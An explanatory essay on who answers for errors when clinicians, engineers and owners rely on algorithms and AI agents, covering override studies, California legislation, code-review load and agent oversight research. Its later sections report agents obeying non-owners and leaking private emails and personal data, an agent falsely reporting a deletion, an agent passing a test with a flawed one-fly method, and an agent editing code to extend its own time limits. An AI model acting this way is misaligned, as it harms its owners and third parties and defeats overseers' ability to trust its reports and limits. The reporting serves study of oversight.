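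It is more useful to know whether the recommendations clinicians override are the incorrect ones. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* provides some evidence, although its clinicians judged stored images rather than treating patients. They made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

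| Clinicians | Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed | Right when they rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 50 of 76 (66%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 157 of 187 (84%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 (80%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Clinicians were right 96% of the time when they accepted the AI's diagnosis, but in only 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected it. The AI was wrong in those 33 cases, so accepting every diagnosis would have produced more correct answers only if the AI was right in more than 33 of the other 71.

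The junior residents' poor record supports Woods's argument that users need expertise to recognise a bad answer. But professors, who rejected the AI's diagnosis most often, were no better than senior residents at choosing when to reject it, though the numbers are small.

### Permission to disagree

Professional bodies generally leave responsibility with the clinician. The American Nurses Association's 2015 code of ethics holds nurses accountable for their practice even when technology fails. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised that physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI.

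Hospitals say clinicians are free to disagree with an algorithm. Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that decisions remain with its care teams. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at one of its hospitals, estimated that half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Staff may reject an alert's conclusion, but they have no authority to put off evaluating it because another patient needs them more.

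Some nurses may have less freedom than that. Senator Ed Markey said at a hearing that nurses had told him they could not override clinical software without permission, MeriTalk reported. In October 2025, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate to protect clinicians' independent judgement. LegiScan (2025) lists no action on the bill since then.

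California came closer to changing the law with a bill, AB 2575, that would have prohibited employers from retaliating against health workers solely for overriding or relying on a clinical algorithm. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing in court that a clinician's failure to override the algorithm was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends their own liability. The union National Nurses United (2026) said this would prevent developers and hospitals from scapegoating the worker who had used the tool. Defendants could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault.

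Associations of doctors and hospitals opposed the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called it too broad and said its requirements would burden tools that had worked well for years and leave clinicians less time for patients.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected because the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. This is a fair criticism of the retaliation rule, but it does not apply to the lawsuit rule, which the veto message did not discuss.

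Newsom did sign AB 1979, one of seven AI bills that unions won out of the nine they sought (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). From January 2027, the law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed clinicians keep their independent judgement (Reed Smith, *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*).

California has therefore strengthened clinicians' authority but has done less to protect them from blame. Under an existing law, a company or hospital cannot defend itself by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it can still try to argue that a nurse or doctor should have overruled the system.

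### Ordinary reliance or a double bind

Many doctors would say that answering for an algorithm's advice is nothing new. A physician who prescribes a drug because of a blood test answers for the prescription, though she did not run the test and could not have checked the laboratory's chemistry. Patients benefit when clinicians use good algorithms, just as they do when clinicians use good tests. In the ear study, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed only 46 right answers to wrong ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that decision-support systems have been linked to reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors. If clinicians no longer answered for what they signed, they might check it less carefully.

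This argument is sound when an algorithm's advice meets the conditions that make it reasonable to rely on a blood test. The physician usually knows roughly how often the test is wrong. She can repeat it or compare it with the patient's symptoms, and nobody orders her to treat a result she doubts. If she prescribes sensibly and the result turns out to be false, her colleagues are likely to accept that she had good reason to trust it. When these conditions are missing, a clinician who answers for an algorithm's advice is much closer to a double bind.

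The clinicians in these cases lacked different things. Hart had better evidence than the software but was ordered to ignore that evidence. The radiologists in the lawsuits had the scan and full authority to interpret it, so they were not in a bind when they made the diagnosis. But jurors who did not know the AI's error rate judged them more harshly for disagreeing with the AI. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, struggled to work out what alerts meant. Her unit tried a chest sensor that reported changes in vital signs without specifics, and she often followed up on alarms and found nothing wrong.

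Hospitals can provide several of these conditions themselves. UC Davis Health tried the sensor for about a year alongside its existing monitors and did not adopt it, because its alerts offered no clear advantage. Hospitals in California should also find it easier to learn a tool's limits. Reed Smith says developers have generally been unwilling to provide this information, but a law on biased algorithms will require them to disclose how they evaluated a system's performance and limitations. A hospital could pass this on to its clinicians, who would then know how far to trust the tool and could cite its error rates in their defence.

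Nurses also need a quick way to challenge an order that follows from an alert. The nuclear workers Bourrier studied could not change a procedure themselves, but they could quickly reach an engineer who could. Hart's dispute ended well because a physician happened to overhear it. If a protocol sent such objections straight to a physician, nurses would not have to rely on one overhearing them.

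## People who answer for the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes a goal from a user, plans the steps and carries them out with other software. Agents now write code, send messages and buy things, while a named person or organisation answers for the result. People who supervise agents often see a mistake only after it has taken effect, whereas a nurse who doubts an algorithm's alert can object before anyone treats the patient, as Adam Hart did.

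With Woods's hypothetical expert system, a bad answer harmed nobody until the user acted on it, and the user's own pace limited the damage. An agent removes both protections. Suppose an agent handling a shop's refunds starts misreading the returns policy at nine in the morning. If it pays 40 wrong refunds an hour and the manager first checks at noon, 120 customers already have money the shop did not owe them. The manager can reverse those refunds only by asking the customers to return the money.

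Stanford Law School's essay *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that organisations normally assign responsibility at identifiable decision points. An agent can combine several decisions, so the chance to intervene may have passed before anyone sees the result.

A company can avoid this by requiring a supervisor to approve every step the agent takes. The agent then goes back to only recommending actions, and the supervisor loses much of the time it was supposed to save. If the volume is high, the supervisor may also approve steps with little review. The Stanford essay cites reports that a system at the American health insurer Cigna let company physicians deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The physicians still had the authority to disagree with any denial, but they could not have read the claims in that time.

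### An engineer who has to approve AI-written code

Suppose a software company lets agents write code but requires a named engineer to approve each proposed change, called a pull request, before it enters the product. The engineer can refuse any change, but whether she has effective authority depends largely on how many she has to review and how long she has for each.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so has an interest in finding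 that review is a bottleneck.

The survey coverage gives no review times, so this example uses invented ones to show how the rule can fail. Before the company adopts agents, the engineer spends 10 hours a week reviewing 20 pull requests at 30 minutes each. Afterward, the number rises by 25% to 25 a week, and each needs 36 minutes because the changes are larger, so she needs 15 hours. If her manager still allows 10, she has 24 minutes for each pull request, two-thirds of the time it needs.

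A person who answers for an AI agent's work can approve changes she has not fully understood and answer for their defects, or hold them back and answer for the delay. This is a double bind only if she can neither reduce the number of changes nor move the deadline. If she can do either, her job is demanding, but she has the authority to do it properly.

She could also ask another program to review the code. In the survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. This saves time, but an agent that misunderstood the task may repeat the mistake when it checks the result. Only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Without a standard, an engineer cannot know in advance how much review is enough, and her managers may decide that after something has gone wrong.

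Some companies also use AI to enforce their engineering standards. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet company, does this with rules that had previously only been documented. This could catch routine violations before they reach a person. It also gives more of the decision to a machine, so the engineer needs to know what it checks and what she still has to decide herself.

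Robert C. Martin, the programmer who wrote *Clean Code*, wrote in July 2026 that he read none of the code his agents produced, because that was the only way to benefit from their productivity. He relied instead on a large set of tests and quality measures. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes him and notes that he has since walked back some of this. Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but then conceded that reading code had never been foolproof either.

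Martin's method can preserve a good deal of authority, because whoever writes the tests decides what the agent may deliver. But it works only for faults the tests can detect.

### What supervising an agent requires

A team of biologists and computer scientists found such a fault in an agent that had passed their test. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes fieldwork with the team in a computational biology laboratory. The team was testing whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. It set the tasks, ran the agents and examined their results and logs.

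In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Its answer fell within the permitted margin of error, but when the researchers checked its method, they found that it had used only one fly, whose speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

If five flies average 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres a second, the middle fly's speed equals the group average of 10. Using the middle fly's speed as the average could give a badly wrong answer for another group. A supervisor who checked only the result would have approved the method and might have used it again.

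Passi and Singh examine three ways of overseeing an agent, which take place at different times.

| Practice | When it happens | Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc auditing | After the agent has finished | Records are long, scattered and hard to interpret | Five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents |
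| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | The user has to understand events as quickly as they happen | An error of one video frame could attach every label to the wrong moment of a fly's walk, while the graph still looked plausible |
| Steering | Before the agent starts | Too little guidance leaves the agent guessing, and too much defeats the purpose of delegating | The laboratory's supervisor worried that a detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test |

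The laboratory's lead researcher could quickly check the analysis of a fly's walk by plotting the positions of its left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Passi and Singh use this example to argue that designers should show people a few meaningful signs of trouble instead of everything the agent does. The example only partly supports their argument, because the check would miss the one-frame error. To catch that error, someone would still have to know that one programming language numbers frames from zero and another from one.

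Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components: adequate knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a user who cannot tell what the agent has done does not know when to stop it. They say builders tend to offer pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect knowledge and observation. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, for example, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before consequential actions and they could stop it at any time.

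Like Bainbridge, they warn that greater reliability can make supervision harder, since people grow complacent about a machine that is nearly always right.

The recommendations differ for the people who build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, provide clear controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and select information that suits the user and the task. Deployers should secure access to the agent's records and the right to an independent review, and decide beforehand what counts as an incident. They should make people responsible for oversight only if those people have the time, training, expertise and authority it requires, and should name who can halt an agent, revoke its access or demand that it repeat the work. Oversight should also extend to teams and the whole organisation.

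The fieldwork is good evidence that these difficulties occur, even among specialists whose job was to look for an agent's faults. An office worker with less expertise would probably find them harder to overcome. But Passi and Singh did not test whether their recommendations improve oversight or measure how much they would cost.

### Agents that obey strangers

The person who answers for an agent may also lose control of it to someone else. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments in February 2026 with six agents that ran continuously and had their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat service. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to find weaknesses in the agents, often by posing as people with a legitimate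 reason to ask for help.

The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners if nothing looked obviously harmful. They ran commands, moved files and disclosed private emails. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash supplied 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine emails. He also asked another agent, Doug, to arrange a meeting with its owner. Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused, but revealed the owner's private email address.

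An agent's response could depend more on how a request was worded than on what it would disclose. The researchers planted invented personal details in the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. It refused to give a stranger the social security number contained in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number, a bank account and medical information.

Owners could not always rely on an agent's report of what it had done. A researcher asked Ash, an agent she did not own, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, and she approved. It then reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the email still in the online mailbox, and Ash could not use its email until he reinstalled the software.

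These experiments show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. The researchers were looking for failures and had let the agents run any command. The software was at an early stage, and both models now have successors. The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge the sender of an email.

Even so, the cases show a form of the mismatch that earlier automation rarely produced. Pilots and designers have authority over an autopilot, but an agent that reads incoming messages may give some of its owner's authority to whoever writes them, who may be anonymous. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to respond to people according to their roles. Ash and Jarvis did not do this reliably, yet their owners would have been the obvious people to blame.

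### Where the blame lands

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, where cooling water drained through a jammed valve. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on the level in another tank, which remained full. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started. Newspapers attributed the accident mainly to human error, and a presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident without human failures.

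Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to judging their actions separately from the poor displays and from managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Her case is stronger than a general plea to excuse operators because it identifies other people who could have prevented the confusion.

The term "moral crumple zone" describes who takes the blame after a failure, while "double bind" describes a person's position before the outcome. Either can occur without the other. The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the situation and apparently saw no dilemma when they stopped the pumps, yet they took much of the blame. The engineer with too many pull requests is in a double bind even if all the code works. She becomes a moral crumple zone only if the code fails and the company blames her for a defect she had no time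 to find.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a fair investigation could clear the engineer after a failure, but she would still have 25 changes to review the following week. Not everyone who answers for an agent is a moral crumple zone. An owner who knowingly gives an untested agent open access to private email has made a choice, and it may be fair to blame them for it. Whether the term applies depends on how much control the person had, which Douer and Meyer's measure tries to estimate.

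### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue in *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026) that once agents are autonomous enough, there may be no legitimate way to divide responsibility among the individuals involved. The paper concerns people and agents who influence each other in a loop. The engineer and a coding agent form such a loop if her comments change what the agent writes and its code changes her next comments.

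They require a division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

- A party can bear responsibility only if it had a causal effect on the outcome.
- Its share cannot exceed the probability with which it could foresee the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
- At least one party must have more than a trivial share.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

They then multiply two measures of each agent's autonomy. Executive autonomy is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *L* be the lowest product among the agents in the loop, and let *n* be the number of people and agents in it. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that for some outcomes, no party's foresight can exceed 1 − *L*. The shares can then add up to no more than

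*n* × (1 − *L*).

If this is less than 1, the four conditions cannot all hold. That happens when *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold the paper calls the accountability horizon.

For one engineer and one agent, the threshold is 0.5. If both kinds of autonomy are 0.8, their product is 0.64, so each party can bear at most 36% of the responsibility. That leaves 28% that neither can bear.

The final arithmetic is correct, but the argument does not establish the limit on foresight. Tibebu and Shemtaga show, at most, that a person has little information about what the agent will do. The person may still be able to predict an outcome with high probability. Suppose the agent rewrites a program in unpredictable ways, nearly all of which delay its release. The engineer may be 95% sure of a delay without knowing what the agent will write, but the formula would limit her foresight to 36%.

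The second condition also causes problems when no autonomy is involved. Suppose the engineer and a colleague knowingly approve a change that has a 1% chance of erasing customers' records, and it does. Under the condition, each could bear at most 1% of the responsibility, leaving at least 98% unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the parties' foresight adds up to at least 100%. The condition is also not a good guide to fairness, because people who knowingly take a small risk with someone else's property can reasonably answer for all the damage.

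The theorem therefore gives weak support to the claim that organisations could use it to check whether their rules can work. None of the paper's three worked examples crosses the threshold. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, against a threshold of about 0.667 for both, and a government system has no loop. The trading system crosses the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga increase its agents' autonomy. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, but acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

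The paper also claims that more transparency or auditing cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. This is largely a matter of definition, because its model counts greater transparency as a reduction in epistemic autonomy. If readable records reduced the coding agent's epistemic autonomy from 0.8 to 0.6, the product would fall to 0.48, below the threshold. The company would reasonably call this better oversight, and according to the paper, it would make full accountability possible again.

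The impossibility also applies only to cases that nobody outside the loop affected. The theorem is therefore no argument against making the manufacturer answer for how it built the agent, or managers answer for how much work they gave it. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest assigning responsibility to groups, and note that courts can already hold several defendants liable for the same harm.

### Slowing agents, moving responsibility and designing for joint work

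In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the models' development in 2027 and beyond. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

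The second requirement addresses a known problem. Passi and Singh recount how Sakana AI set time limits on experiments run by its "AI Scientist", an agent for automating research. When some experiments ran too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A model that followed Microsoft's draft would stop and leave the experiment unfinished. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, so the draft is evidence of what the company wants, not of how its models behave.

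A stop like this is one of three remedies that could help the engineer who approves AI-written code.

| Remedy | What it could give the engineer | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Slower agents that people can stop | Time to understand a change, and a way to halt a bad run | She has to notice the problem, and stopping an agent does not undo what it has done |
| Responsibility on the deployer or maker | Protection from blame for defects she had no reasonable chance of finding | She still has too much to review unless the company changes the work |
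| Systems designed for joint work | A clear account of what the agent did, and easy ways to redirect it | She may still lack time and still answer for the result |

A stop button is most useful when an agent works slowly enough for its supervisor to notice a mistake. For messages and purchases, a delay before the agent completes the action would often help more, because a recipient may read a message before anyone presses the button. Delays slow the agent's work, however, so a company would have reason to reserve them for actions that are harmful or hard to reverse.

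Making deployers responsible gives the people who control the volume of work a reason to limit it. Responsibility has to shift within the company too, because an engineer who loses her job over a missed defect gains little if her employer pays the customers' damages. Deployers should also answer for the access they give a model, but its maker is better placed to answer for faults that no deployer can correct, such as a tendency to accept whatever strangers tell it.

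The company can still discourage careless approvals by holding the engineer responsible for problems that a careful reviewer would find in the time available. Designing the agent for joint work, as Klein, Woods and colleagues proposed, would help her find more problems in that time, but her manager would still have to decide how many changes to send her.

In the invented example, the engineer has ten hours a week and needs 36 minutes to review each change properly, so she can review 16. The company could set that as her limit and let the other nine wait. A manager who wanted them sooner would have to find another reviewer or approve them personally.
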